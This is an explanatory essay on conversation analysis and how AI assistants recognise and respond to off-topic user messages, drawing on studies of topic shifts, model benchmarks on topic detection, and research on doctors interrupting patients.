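# Conversation analysis and how AI assistants handle off-topic talk

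## What conversation analysis studies, and why off-topic talk is hard for AI assistants

Conversation analysis is the study of recorded, transcribed interaction. Its practitioners ask what each turn does and how the next speaker responds to it. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed the field within sociology in the 1960s. They first studied ordinary conversation, and later researchers applied the method to courtrooms, news interviews, clinics and classrooms. Conversation analysts have described how people change the subject and return to it, and how professionals keep a conversation on task.

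Businesses have a related problem when they set up an AI assistant to book flights or suggest recipes and customers bring up other things as well. The assistant can give the same refusal every time or ignore what the customer said, and customers have reason to dislike both. How much the research on human talk can help depends on the kind of evidence behind it.

### Recordings, collections and the next turn

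When the field began, many linguists agreed with Noam Chomsky that real talk was too disorderly to study, and worked with sentences they had made up. Conversation analysts studied real conversations instead. According to Goodwin and Heritage's *Conversation Analysis* (1990), they avoid role plays, experiments and invented dialogue because these narrow the range of what people do. They prefer recordings to notes because notes lose detail, and because a later researcher can go back to the same recording with a different question.

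Transcripts in conversation analysis include false starts, stretched vowels, overlaps and silences timed to a tenth of a second. Schegloff's 1990 chapter *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction* analyzes a much-studied telephone call from 1974 almost line by line. A teenager called Bonnie asks Jim, her on-and-off boyfriend, to lend her his gun. "My gun?" he says. She says "Yeah", and after a full second of silence, which the transcript records on its own line, he asks which gun she means.

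The analyst collects instances of a single practice from many such recordings. Schegloff said in the interview *On conversation analysis* that his first published study dealt with some 500 instances. NIH's *Conversation Analysis*, a primer for medical researchers, shows how a collection can test a claim. Suppose the claim is that starting a question with a name, as in "Gene, do you want another piece of cake?", selects the next speaker. Then Gene should usually answer, and when someone else does, there should be some sign of difficulty, however brief. If the speakers never treat an exception as odd, the regularity probably matters only to the analyst.

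The same idea underlies the field's best-known rule, that analysts must support their reading of a turn with the next speaker's response. *Next-turn proof procedure* (van Burgsteden, 2023) illustrates the rule with a remark about the weather. One speaker says it is a beautiful day, "isn't it?", and the other replies, "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The first speaker could be asking for confirmation or inviting a second opinion. The reply confirms the remark and gives an opinion, so the second speaker evidently took the remark as both.

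As van Burgsteden points out, "proof" is too strong a word for this. A turn means something even if nobody replies, and people sometimes dodge the point when they reply. In one rape trial, the defence lawyer cross-examining the alleged victim suggested that she had known the defendant was interested in her. After 1.3 seconds she answered that he had asked how she had been, "just stuff like that". She could see what the lawyer was implying and avoided it, so her answer doesn't show that she thought the question was about greetings. Analysts therefore also look at how the speaker constructed the first turn and how other speakers use the same construction elsewhere. With that caution, anyone studying an AI assistant can apply the rule by using what users type straight after its reply as evidence.

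### Turns, pairs and preferences

A turn is what one person says before another takes over, so the exchange about the weather contains two. A sequence is a series of turns that together carry out a course of action. Before Bonnie asks Jim for the gun, she asks whether he would do her a favour, and he says it depends on the favour but tells her to go ahead. Those two turns form a short, separate sequence that prepares for the request.

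Many sequences develop from paired actions, which analysts call adjacency pairs. A greeting calls for a greeting and a question calls for an answer. In *Adjacency pair*, Eilittä and Vatanen (2025) give an example from a Finnish telephone call in which one speaker asks "Is your mummy there" and the other answers "Yes". If the second action doesn't come, people notice and may pursue it. In another example, a small boy calls his father three times and touches his neck before the father says "what".

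Other turns create much less pressure to reply. Eilittä and Vatanen also describe a group of people shovelling dung in a sheep stable. One of them, Toomas, remarks that the job seems bottomless. Nobody speaks for more than half a minute, and this is no great problem, because people can reply to a passing remark but don't have to.

When a first turn allows different responses, they are rarely equal. A preferred response goes along with what the first speaker started, and the speaker gives it promptly and simply. For example, the answer "Oh yeah" to "Do you want a knife?" comes so quickly that it overlaps the question. A dispreferred response usually comes later and with more words around it. Asked "Are you coming on Friday?", a friend pauses and says, "Well, I'd like to, but my sister's visiting." Analysts call the sister's visit an account, meaning a reason for not doing what the previous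 turn asked for.

Preference in this sense is a public pattern, which most analysts distinguish from what people privately want. Schegloff gives the example of hosts who feel obliged to invite someone they would rather not see, and a guest who accepts but would rather stay at home. People can also accept in the form usual for a refusal, or refuse in the form usual for an acceptance. According to Pillet-Shore's *Preference* (2023), a late acceptance can sound reluctant, and a quick refusal with no reason given can sound rude. An assistant's stock refusal is also quick and gives no reason, though whether it strikes people the same way on a screen is a separate question.

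Institutional talk is talk organised around a job, such as a consultation, a helpline call or an interview. A doctor in the NIH primer asks, "And do you have any other medical problems?" The patient says, "Uh No". Seven seconds of silence follow, which would be awkward in ordinary conversation, and then the doctor continues down the list with heart disease. The job affects what people may contribute and how they hear each other. The same primer describes a nurse's first home visit to a new mother in Britain. The nurse, apparently noticing the baby chewing on something, comments on it. The father agrees, but the mother treats the comment as a hint that the child is hungry and defends herself against it. By the next-turn rule, her reply is good evidence that she heard the comment as part of an inspection, but weaker evidence that the nurse was conducting one.

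### Why "the topic" is hard to name

Schegloff gives six reasons to doubt that one can write down the topic of a conversation and mark everything else as off-topic. Even a single sentence may have no one topic that an analyst could defend, and the problem is worse with several sentences. People also change subject gradually, so the drift of a whole stretch of talk stays unclear even when each sentence is clear. People can often tell that a turn is on the same topic as the one before without being able to say what that topic is.

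His fourth reason is that speakers sometimes name their topic aloud, but for a purpose. In one of Sacks's examples, someone says "We were in an automobile discussion", which restarts the subject and invites a newcomer to join in. An analyst's label serves no such purpose, so it is unclear what would make it the right one. The remaining two reasons are about what talk is for. Asking only what people are talking about overlooks what they are doing by talking, and chatting about a topic is just one of the things they do.

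In Bonnie's call, about eighty transcript lines separate her request from Jim's "Yeah, you can use it". In between, they discuss which gun, how long it should be, a pantomime for her drama class, whether she will perform it in front of the whole school, a record called *Annie Get Your Gun*, and whether she is any good as an actress. The subject moves far from guns, but the conversation stays coherent because Jim has yet to answer her request.

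*Topic* (Olguín, 2026) gives a shorter case from Sacks's lectures. Someone hoping to rent an apartment mentions having a fourteen-year-old son, and the landlord says that's all right. The applicant adds, "I also have a dog," and the landlord replies, "Oh, I'm sorry." Sons and dogs would be an odd pair in most conversations, but they belong together here because either one might lead the landlord to turn the applicant down.

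Schegloff sees some use in the notion of topic, but he considers it far from straightforward and only one of the things that hold talk together. Yang (2019) makes a stronger case for topic in *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, a thesis based on recorded telephone calls. Participants attend to topics as they talk and look back on conversations in terms of them, and Yang finds that they manage topics in systematic ways. The two positions are compatible if a topic is what the participants show it to be by how they connect their turns. On that definition, it takes more than one person to make a topic. In a call that Olguín analyses, a mother is handing the telephone to her son when her daughter, on the other end, announces that Daddy has found a baby called Macarena completely changed. The mother says "Oh really", and the daughter merely confirms it. Macarena becomes a topic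 only when the mother starts asking questions, about what he says and whether the baby is chubby.

The daughter's announcement is also a disjunctive shift, a change of topic that breaks openly with the preceding talk. Olguín reports that such breaks tend to come when talk is not flowing: at the start of a conversation, near a possible end, or once a topic has closed down. In ordinary conversation, topics more often change through stepwise transition, in which each turn connects to the one before and the subject changes by degrees. A disjunctive shift happens at an identifiable point, which speakers often mark. A stepwise transition may have no single turn at which the subject changed, even though comparing the beginning with the end shows that it did.

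A tangent here means a user's turn, or part of one, that departs from the conversation's current task. Jim's question about why Bonnie wants a gun leads to talk of her drama class, but it isn't a tangent because he is deciding whether to lend her the gun.

### Operators, scope and two ways to fail

An AI assistant's task usually comes from someone outside the conversation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes operators, the businesses and developers who build on the model, from users, the people who then talk to it. Operators typically give the model standing instructions in a system prompt. They often aren't following the conversation as it happens, and users may be unable to see the instructions. The assistant has to apply those instructions to remarks the operator didn't anticipate.

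An assistant's scope is the range of requests its operator has instructed it to handle. Sometimes the operator states the limits explicitly. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss current weather conditions, presumably so that customers don't rely on it to predict flight delays. More often, the instructions only describe the assistant's job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a developer who sets up an agent for a recipe app and a user who asks it for the latest sports news. The instructions don't forbid discussing sport, but OpenAI considers the request a breach of their spirit. Anthropic thinks an assistant for a particular software product can typically help with a general coding question, because the operator would probably want it to.

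Operators tend to define an assistant's scope by subject, such as recipes, flights or software, but conversation gets much of its coherence from what the speakers are doing. An assistant that checked each message against a list of permitted subjects would have cut Jim off when the drama class came up.

An AI assistant is rigid when it treats every off-topic message the same way, regardless of what the message says or how it relates to the task. Suppose a recipe assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can only help with recipes and cooking." That is a passable answer to someone who wants the football scores, but a rigid one to someone who has just said they burnt their hand on the pan. A single reply can't show rigidity with certainty, because rigidity means giving the same reply to different messages.

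Evasion is appearing to answer a question without answering it, or changing the subject without saying so. If a user asks the same assistant for the sports news, it might reply, "There's always something exciting going on in sport! Shall we find you some snacks for the big match?" The assistant hasn't given the user any news or said that it won't.

OpenAI's own model answer in the recipe case is borderline. It says "My area of expertise is culinary recipes and advice", then offers to find a recipe or give cooking tips. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* points out that this reply avoids saying it won't help with the sports news. Most users would work that out, because the stated speciality serves as an account, so the reply is a much milder case than the one about snacks. But it still leaves out the refusal, which Anthropic explicitly asks for. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude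 should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI has since moved the same way, at least in its headings. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" among the changes made to the Model Spec that August.

Correcting either evasion or rigidity tends to cause the other. Telling a model to refuse plainly every time stops the evasion but makes the model nearly rigid. A model told to be warm and keep the conversation moving can easily leave out the refusal.

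### A passenger changes a flight

In an invented example of the difficulty, a user rebooking a flight with an airline's assistant types: "I need to move my Saturday flight to Thursday. I'm going to see my dad, he's in hospital." The user's next message is about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting: "They've put him on warfarin. Is that safe at his age?"

The conversation moves from the flight to the reason for it, then to the father and his medicine, with no open break between messages. This is a stepwise transition, and it ends at a question no airline can be expected to answer. The two departures from the topic also call for different responses. The remark about the hospital explains the request and suggests that Thursday matters more than the fare. Like Toomas's remark, it does not strictly require a reply, but it could be the beginning of a troubles-telling, talk in which someone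 discloses a personal difficulty and a sympathetic response is expected. The question about warfarin is the first half of a pair, and the user will notice if no answer follows. It may express worry as well as ask for information. The original request is also still unresolved, since the user's ticket is for Saturday.

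## Recognising that a user has changed the topic

The airline passenger switches from a flight to a medicine without announcing a change of subject. People often do announce one, because listeners assume each turn is about the previous one unless something suggests otherwise. A speaker who wants to say something unrelated therefore has to cancel that assumption. Conversation analysts have described how speakers do this and when they tend to, though some of the signs disappear when people type.

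### How speakers mark a departure

Schegloff and Sacks described misplacement marking, in which the speaker admits that a remark is out of place, often by saying "by the way". Olguín lists other examples. Candidates in the 2016 Republican primary debates used "first" to say something of their own before answering a question. People in focus groups ask permission to leave the subject, or apologise for doing so. Speakers can also lower their voice to keep an aside separate from the main talk.

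In *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation*, Riou (2017) measured how common some of these signs are in six recorded fifteen-minute conversations between friends or relatives. Riou divided the conversations into 2,606 units, each of which could have been a complete turn, and judged that 212 of them began a new topic. A second coder, who didn't know which signs Riou was interested in, went through a third of the material. The two coders' agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

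Riou then tested three cues in 450 of the units. The odds that a unit began a new topic were 4.6 times as high with a question, 4.0 times as high with an unusually wide pitch range for that speaker, and 2.5 times as high with an opening such as "so", "oh" or "you know". At least two of the cues appeared in 40 per cent of the units that changed the topic and 8 per cent of those that continued it.

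No single cue is reliable. Across all the recordings, only 52 of the 243 units in the form of a question, about one in five, began a new topic. In the smaller sample, 17 per cent of the topic changes had none of the three cues. In one of these, a woman called Pam gasps loudly while her partner is speaking. He says "what", and she tells him, "Natalie asked me about Santa Claus today." Her sentence has none of the cues, but her gasp has already broken off the previous topic.

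A text-based assistant can't hear a gasp or a change of pitch. It can still use opening words and questions as signs of a new topic, but questions are probably a weaker sign than they were in Riou's recordings, since people mostly ask assistants for things.

### Where changes tend to fall

The position of a remark can show that it starts a new topic even when its wording doesn't. One of Riou's speakers, Alina, has been talking about her husband's colleagues. The talk dwindles to a sniff and a "hm" from her listener. She then says, "I went and saw their house the other night," and the conversation moves on to the house.

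Jefferson studied how topics fade like this. Participants pass up chances to add anything, and silences lengthen. Yang reviews subtler signs that Jefferson and others found in what listeners say, such as offering only a short acknowledgement, summing up what the other person has said, or giving a verdict that doesn't quite fit. In one of Jefferson's examples, a speaker says it will be about a month before anyone can tell, and the listener answers, "oh how really lovely". Olguín notes that after a lapse people sometimes return to the old topic instead of starting a new one.

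Button and Casey studied how people bring up new topics at the start of a conversation and near its possible end. On the telephone, the first topic after the greetings is usually the reason for the call. Once the two people have started to end the call, asking a question such as "What's new?" shows that the speaker is willing to keep talking. It also lets the other person choose the subject or say that there is nothing to report.

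Maynard (1980) found that changes of topic often followed a disagreement or came when the listener had failed to take up what the speaker was saying. If that holds for typed exchanges, a user who suddenly changes the subject may be reacting to the assistant's last reply. The reply may have missed the point, or the user may not want to argue with it.

Typing removes much of this evidence too. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, a 2026 paper on telling human talk from model output, notes that people interrupt each other and murmur acknowledgements, whereas a language model waits for the user to finish. A long gap between messages may only mean that the user has stepped away. A message such as "Great, thanks" is probably the closest a chat comes to a closing remark, and a question that follows it is more likely to start a new topic than one asked while a request is still open.

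### What makes two remarks one topic

Markers and position help identify topic changes that happen at a clear point. When the subject drifts, an assistant has to judge whether a remark belongs to the task, and markers and position don't settle that. In Sacks's rental exchange, what belongs depends on the activity of renting a flat. Sacks called the link between the applicant's son and dog co-class membership, because either could disqualify a tenant.

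Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a remark belongs to the topic. If the applicant had said, "I play the drums," any landlord would see the relevance, even though the remark has nothing to do with children or animals. "My son used to have a dog" repeats the key words of both original remarks but gives the landlord no reason to turn the applicant down. To tell relevant remarks from irrelevant ones, an assistant has to know what the user is trying to do and what could affect it.

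Even people who agree about the activity can divide a conversation more or less finely. Switchboard is a widely used collection of recorded telephone conversations, averaging about six minutes each. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* includes one account that puts the number of topics per call at one or two, and cites a later study of 215 of the calls that counted about eight, each lasting about twelve turns. Both counts may be right, because a conversation about holidays can also be divided into talk about airports, then hotels, then the weather.

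Programs that detect changes of topic are hard to score. Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, compared detection methods on eight collections of dialogue whose compilers had divided topics in different ways. A program's score depended more on how readily it marked a boundary than on which method it used. Even programs that ignored meaning scored competitively if they marked about the right number of boundaries. A high score may therefore show that a program divides talk as finely as the people who labelled it, not that it is especially good at finding where the topic changed.

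### Ten models and a spliced conversation

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, avoided arguments about where a topic ends by creating the breaks themselves. They followed the opening turns of one conversation with the opening turns of another. They labelled the first user message after the join as a new topic and every other message as a refinement of the current one. The material included factual questions and answers based on Wikipedia and social chat between people playing assigned characters.

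For each user message after the first, a model had to reply, label the message as a new topic or a refinement, and list the earlier messages relevant to it. The models were given no examples. Sinha and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of a model's "new topic" labels that were correct with the share of real topic changes it identified. A perfect score is 1. At a real change, the correct list of earlier messages was always empty, so they also calculated an over-carry rate, the share of real changes at which the model listed any earlier message as relevant.

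The results for joins with no cue phrase were as follows.

| Model | Factual questions: F1 for new topics | Factual questions: over-carry | Social chat: F1 for new topics | Social chat: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 78% | 0.63 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88% | 0.55 | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 76% | 0.30 | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | under 1% | 0.49 | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
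| GPT-4o | 0.70 | under 1% | 0.62 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.37 | 3% | 0.50 | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | under 1% | 0.70 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | under 1% | 0.71 | 5% |
| o3 | 0.97 | under 1% | 0.76 | 31% |

On the factual questions, the three best models were o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model but did badly, so reasoning was evidently not enough by itself. The top three did worse on social chat, where a new topic brings fewer new names and a change of subject is harder to tell from ordinary rambling.

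GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 of any model on social chat, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every join. Recognising a new topic and disregarding the old one are therefore separate abilities. Sinha and colleagues did not check whether the leftover context made the models' replies worse.

The paper says that Mistral 7B tended to treat the joined conversations as a single thread, but the paper's own figures suggest the opposite. Mistral's F1 for refinements was 0.18 on the factual questions. Refinements made up the great majority of messages, so a model that labelled every message a refinement would still have scored above 0.9 on that measure. Mistral must have labelled most of the refinements as new topics. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.73 and 0.74, which implies that they also mistook many refinements for new topics. In a deployed assistant, this mistake could mean turning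 away a customer who was still on task.

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note" at the start of the new topic. Every model's F1 for new topics rose, though often only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 0.55 to 0.77 on social chat. For o3 on the same material, F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.86 and over-carry fell from 31 to 18 per cent. The phrases did much less to reduce over-carry in the models prone to it, and Gemma's rose slightly on the factual questions.

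A third version used only the factual questions and placed the join anywhere from the second user message to the twentieth. Most models were worse at detecting later joins, with F1 falling quickly in models without reasoning and more gradually in those with it. Models, at least those of this generation, are therefore more likely to miss tangents that come late in a long session.

The splices let the researchers know for certain where the topic changed, but they also made the task unlike most real conversation. The first topic doesn't fade or close before the second begins, and the second starts with somebody's opening message, which rarely depends on anything earlier. Above all, the test has no examples of stepwise movement, though Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real users often change direction only partly, asking for something new about a person or thing they have already mentioned.

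### Unmarked changes, asides and newer models

Two studies from 2025 come closer to covering the missing cases. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis* (Ravi, David and colleagues, 2025) used twelve transcripts of small groups working together, most of them high school students. A model had to link each remark to the earlier remark it continued or mark it as the start of a new thread. After several rounds of practice and discussion, the human coders reached a kappa of 0.89.

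Ravi and colleagues tested seven OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o3-mini. Given a whole transcript and no worked examples, none scored above about 0.40. The models generally did better when given a short stretch at a time, with the earlier remarks already labelled. GPT-4.1 then scored highest, reaching 0.67 with ten remarks at a time.

In a closer look at three transcripts, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.9 on question-and-answer pairs but only about 0.26 on changes of topic. The human coders noted that the students seldom signalled such changes and that subtopics blended together. Following one user is easier than following several teenagers at once, but the low score suggests that the spliced tests overstate how well models detect changes of topic, because real changes are often less distinct.

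In *Hey, wait a minute*, Kim and Misra (2025) studied sentences that mention a second topic in passing. For example, the main point of "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" is that the librarian is famous, so a reply about pasta would normally sound odd. Starting the reply with "Hey, wait a minute" can make it sound natural by signalling a digression.

Kim and Misra had each model write separate replies to the main point and the aside of such a sentence, then compared the probabilities it gave those replies after the full sentence. They tested ten small models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and of four sizes of Qwen2.5. All else being equal, the models gave higher probabilities to replies to the main point. "Hey, wait a minute" weakened that preference compared with "No, that's not true", but it didn't always shift it to the aside, as it does for people. The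 study tested how models respond to a digression cue in a single sentence, so it is only indirect evidence of whether they detect that a user has changed the subject.

Few results exist for newer models. *CompCQR* (2026), which presents a method for turning conversations into search queries, used the same collection of factual questions as Sinha and colleagues, but looked at topic changes that occur within the collection's conversations. GPT-4.1 mini did better at those changes than elsewhere, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse. The test measured whether the right passage was found, so a model could do well without recognising that the topic had changed.

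*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models on real conversations between users and chatbots. It found that 36.4 per cent of users' later messages made sense without anything that came before. A message like this can still be about the current topic, so the figure doesn't measure how often users changed the topic. The study didn't ask the models to identify changes of topic, but it did find that old context could spoil an answer. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug.

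Removing the whole history substantially lowered the quality of replies. Replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked at least as well as keeping them in full. A model that detects a new topic still has to identify which parts of the old one the user is relying on.

### The hospital and the warfarin

In the airline example, "I'm going to see my dad, he's in hospital" is relevant to the task, although it isn't about flights. It gives the reason for the change of date, which could matter if the airline makes exceptions for family emergencies. It isn't a tangent because, like the applicant's dog, it is connected to what came before by what the speaker is trying to get done. Kim and Misra's results suggest a risk that a model will answer the main request and ignore the remark about the hospital. The risk may be smaller here because the remark comes at the end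 of the message, while Kim and Misra placed their asides in the middle of sentences.

The question "Is that safe at his age?" is a tangent, but it has few of the usual signs of one. The passenger doesn't write "by the way". The request to change the flight is still open, so no topic has faded and nobody has begun to say goodbye. The words "him" and "his" refer back to the father, which makes the message look like a continuation. The question form doesn't mark it as a tangent either, since many on-task messages are also questions.

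The best sign that the user has changed the topic is that no answer about warfarin would affect what the assistant does with the ticket. If the father were the passenger and the user asked whether he could safely fly while taking the drug, the question would be directly relevant to the booking, even though an airline's assistant might still be the wrong source of medical advice.

Under Sinha and colleagues' two labels, the warfarin question would count as a new topic. One of the improvements they suggest for assistants is a fixed rule that a model drops all earlier messages when it detects a new topic. Here, that rule would leave the assistant unable to tell who "he" is, with no record that the passenger still needs to travel on Thursday.

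## Deciding whether to follow, postpone or decline a tangent

An assistant that recognises the warfarin question as a tangent can answer it briefly, ask a question to find out whether it matters, postpone it or decline it. The most useful evidence for choosing among these options comes from medicine, where researchers have timed how soon doctors redirect patients and counted the concerns patients never get to discuss.

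### Four ways to respond

A brief answer is often the simplest choice. If a passenger asks about the time difference with Lisbon during a booking, answering takes one line, about as long as refusing. But an answer can invite more questions, and the assistant may be wrong about something its operator never tested it on. The risk of error hardly matters with time zones but could with medicines.

Asking a question makes sense when the reply could change what the assistant does. Suppose the passenger mentions a recent knee operation. This could be small talk, or the passenger could need a wheelchair at the airport, and asking is the easiest way to find out. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and, if a request is unclear, to make a safe guess where they can and state their assumptions. By that standard, asking how the knee is healing would be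 friendly but unnecessary, while asking about the wheelchair would be worthwhile.

Postponing suits a tangent that the assistant can deal with later. A passenger who brings up a lost suitcase while paying for a ticket is probably better off finishing the payment first. The risk is that nobody comes back to the suitcase. In *Improving Patient-Centered Care for Young People in General Practice*, a 23-year-old woman describes a GP who was running late and didn't go into her problems in detail. He told her she was "more than welcome" to talk about them another time, which was kind but left it to her to bring them up again. *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID* describes a similar difficulty when patients mention problems near the end of a consultation, when there may be no time left to discuss them. An assistant that postpones talking about the suitcase should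 therefore say when it will return to the topic, and do so without a reminder.

Declining is appropriate when the operator has ruled the subject out, or when a poor answer could do harm and someone else could give a better one. A quick refusal also saves the user's time. But if the remark mattered, declining can be the worst choice. Anthropic warns Claude against treating refusal as the cautious default, because unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe and usually has a downside, even when refusing is still the right decision.

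### How soon doctors interrupt

Beckman and Frankel (1984) recorded 74 visits to doctors and studied the patient's opening statement, the reply to a question such as "What brings you in today?" On average, the doctors interrupted after 18 seconds, typically to ask about a particular complaint. Patients finished their opening statements in only 23 per cent of the visits.

Marvel and colleagues (1999) repeated the exercise with 264 visits to 29 family doctors, who redirected patients after an average of 23 seconds. According to *Doctor-patient communication*, they usually did so after the first concern the patient mentioned. The doctors obtained a complete list of concerns in 28 per cent of visits. Once the conversation had settled on one concern, the chance of returning to complete the list was only 8 per cent. Patients who completed their list took only about six seconds longer at this stage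 than those who were redirected.

The six-second figure may make interrupting look more pointless than it is, because nobody assigned doctors at random to listen, and a patient with one simple complaint is more likely to finish before the doctor speaks. The 8 per cent figure is more relevant to the design of an assistant. A doctor who redirects a patient may mean to come back to the other concerns, but seldom does.

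The most recent of the three studies, by Singh Ospina and colleagues (2019), first appeared online in 2018. Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research company, reported that the team analysed 112 recorded consultations in Minnesota and Wisconsin, including some at the Mayo Clinic. In just 40 of them, the clinician invited the patient to say what they wanted to discuss. Clinicians interrupted 67 per cent of these patients, after a median of 11 seconds. The patients they didn't interrupt spoke for a median of six seconds.

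The 11-second figure is a median, while the earlier studies reported means, which a few long statements can raise considerably. These figures therefore don't show that doctors have become less patient since 1999.

Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, also objected to how Singh Ospina's team interpreted the results. They argued that if patients needed only six seconds to state their concerns, at least half of those interrupted at 11 seconds should already have finished. Phillips, Singh Ospina and Montori (2019) replied in a letter with the same title that many of the patients who spoke briefly had no concerns to report, and that those with a longer story were only a few seconds into it when the doctor interrupted. The reply is convincing on this point, because the time taken by people with little to say doesn't show how long the others needed. The team also accepted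 that 40 consultations was a small sample.

None of the three studies could establish what patients would have gone on to say. Establishing that requires a separate record of what the patient wanted to discuss.

### "Anything else" and "something else"

Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but they often mention just one in response to an opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson, Elliott and colleagues (2007) tested a way of asking for the rest. They recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a medium-sized town in Pennsylvania. Patients wrote down their concerns before seeing the doctor. The researchers filmed the visit and surveyed the patients afterwards, so they could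 compare what patients had come to discuss with what they discussed.

According to InSight+, an Australian medical magazine, the researchers randomly split the doctors into two groups and trained them to ask a question after the patient had presented the first concern. One group asked whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to deal with at that visit, and the other asked whether there was "something else". The researchers compared these visits with others in which the doctors hadn't been told to ask either question.

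In the comparison visits, 37 per cent of the patients with more than one concern left with a nontrivial concern that the doctor had not dealt with. Among patients who had written down more than one concern, 90 per cent said yes to the "something" question and 53 per cent to the "anything" question. The "something" question eliminated more than three quarters of the unmet concerns. The "anything" question made no clear difference, and neither question made visits longer.

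The likely explanation is that "any" usually goes with negative statements and "some" with positive ones. People say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain". A question containing "anything" therefore leans slightly towards the answer no.

This is stronger evidence than the timing studies because the doctors were randomly assigned which question to ask. It doesn't show that the same word would work in a typed chat. The patients had also written out their concerns shortly before, which may have made them more willing to bring them up. The timing of the question is probably as useful to designers as its wording. The doctors asked after hearing the first concern but before dealing with it, when there was still time to plan the visit. Customer-service chats tend to ask "Is there anything else I can help you with?" at the very end, so they use the weaker wording and also ask at a worse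 time.

Doctors call this kind of planning agenda-setting. The clinician and patient decide at the start what to cover, and *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* cites evidence that this leaves fewer concerns unaddressed or raised at the last minute. In a study described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, patients typed their agendas, and 79 per cent of patients and 74 per cent of clinicians agreed that this improved communication. One patient typed "lumps on my lungs" after a scan during an emergency visit had found a nodule. The clinician said the nodule might have been overlooked if the patient hadn't listed it.

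### Time pressure and useful interruptions

Doctors have good reasons to move patients along. *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care* found that 510 consultations in South Korea lasted 5.11 minutes on average, with follow-up visits averaging 4.61 minutes. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that many clinicians can't realistically complete a visit in the time allowed, whether or not they interrupt the patient.

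Some interruptions also help the patient. In "Questioning a Taboo", a 2017 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Larry Mauksch, who taught family medicine in Seattle, argued that interrupting can be a form of skilful listening. According to *Your Doctor's Interruptions May Be Good for Your Health*, the main reasons are that interruptions can clarify symptoms and help set the agenda. For example, a patient who spends four minutes describing a sore elbow may have no time left to mention chest pain. If the doctor interrupts to ask what else is wrong, the patient is more likely to mention it.

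*Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, by Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues, separates cooperative interruptions from intrusive ones in 84 consultations with 17 doctors. It classes 82.9 per cent of the 2,405 interruptions by doctors and patients as cooperative, so a simple count of interruptions exaggerates the harm. The effect of an interruption depends largely on whether it brings out other concerns or narrows the conversation to the first one.

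A text-based assistant receives the whole message before it replies, so it can't interrupt the user. The closest it can come to redirecting someone early is to answer the first part of a message and ignore the rest. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of conversation-analytic research, describes something similar in Danish check-ups for people with several long-term illnesses. When patients tried to introduce an emotional concern, most doctors responded only minimally and went on with the medical agenda.

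Unlike a doctor, the assistant doesn't have other people waiting, so it has less excuse for doing this. But it still has to consider the user's time. For example, a passenger who wants to change a flight may reasonably object to answering five questions first.

### When to ask

A simple calculation can show when a tangent is worth asking about. A tangent is relevant here if it should change what the assistant does next, either because it affects the task or because someone could be harmed. Let p be the chance that a tangent is relevant, L the loss from missing a relevant tangent, and c the loss from asking about an irrelevant one.

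If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected cost is pL. If it does ask, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, because the question is wasted only when the tangent is irrelevant. Asking is the better choice when (1 − p)c is less than pL, or in other words when

p > c/(c + L).

Suppose an unnecessary question has a penalty of 1 and missing something relevant has a penalty of 10. The assistant should then ask about the tangent if the probability that it matters is above a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values of L in the table below, which keeps c at 1.

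| What the assistant might miss | L | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A seat preference | 1 | 0.50 |
| A need for a wheelchair at the airport | 10 | 0.09 |
| A medical problem that could become serious | 100 | 0.01 |
| A threat to someone's life | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The assistant should ask about a high-risk remark even when it is probably harmless. If L is 100 and there is a 2 per cent chance that the remark is relevant, the assistant should ask, although 98 out of 100 such questions will be unnecessary. Ignoring the patient's brief note about lumps, for example, could cause serious harm.

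The formula assumes that asking always reveals whether the tangent matters, but the "something else" trial suggests that this depends on the question. If a question brings out a relevant concern only a fraction q of the time, the threshold becomes c/(c + qL). If we use the trial's rates of yes answers as rough values for q and set c to 1 and L to 10, the threshold is 0.10 for "something else" and 0.16 for "anything else", so a question that people tend to brush aside is worth asking less often.

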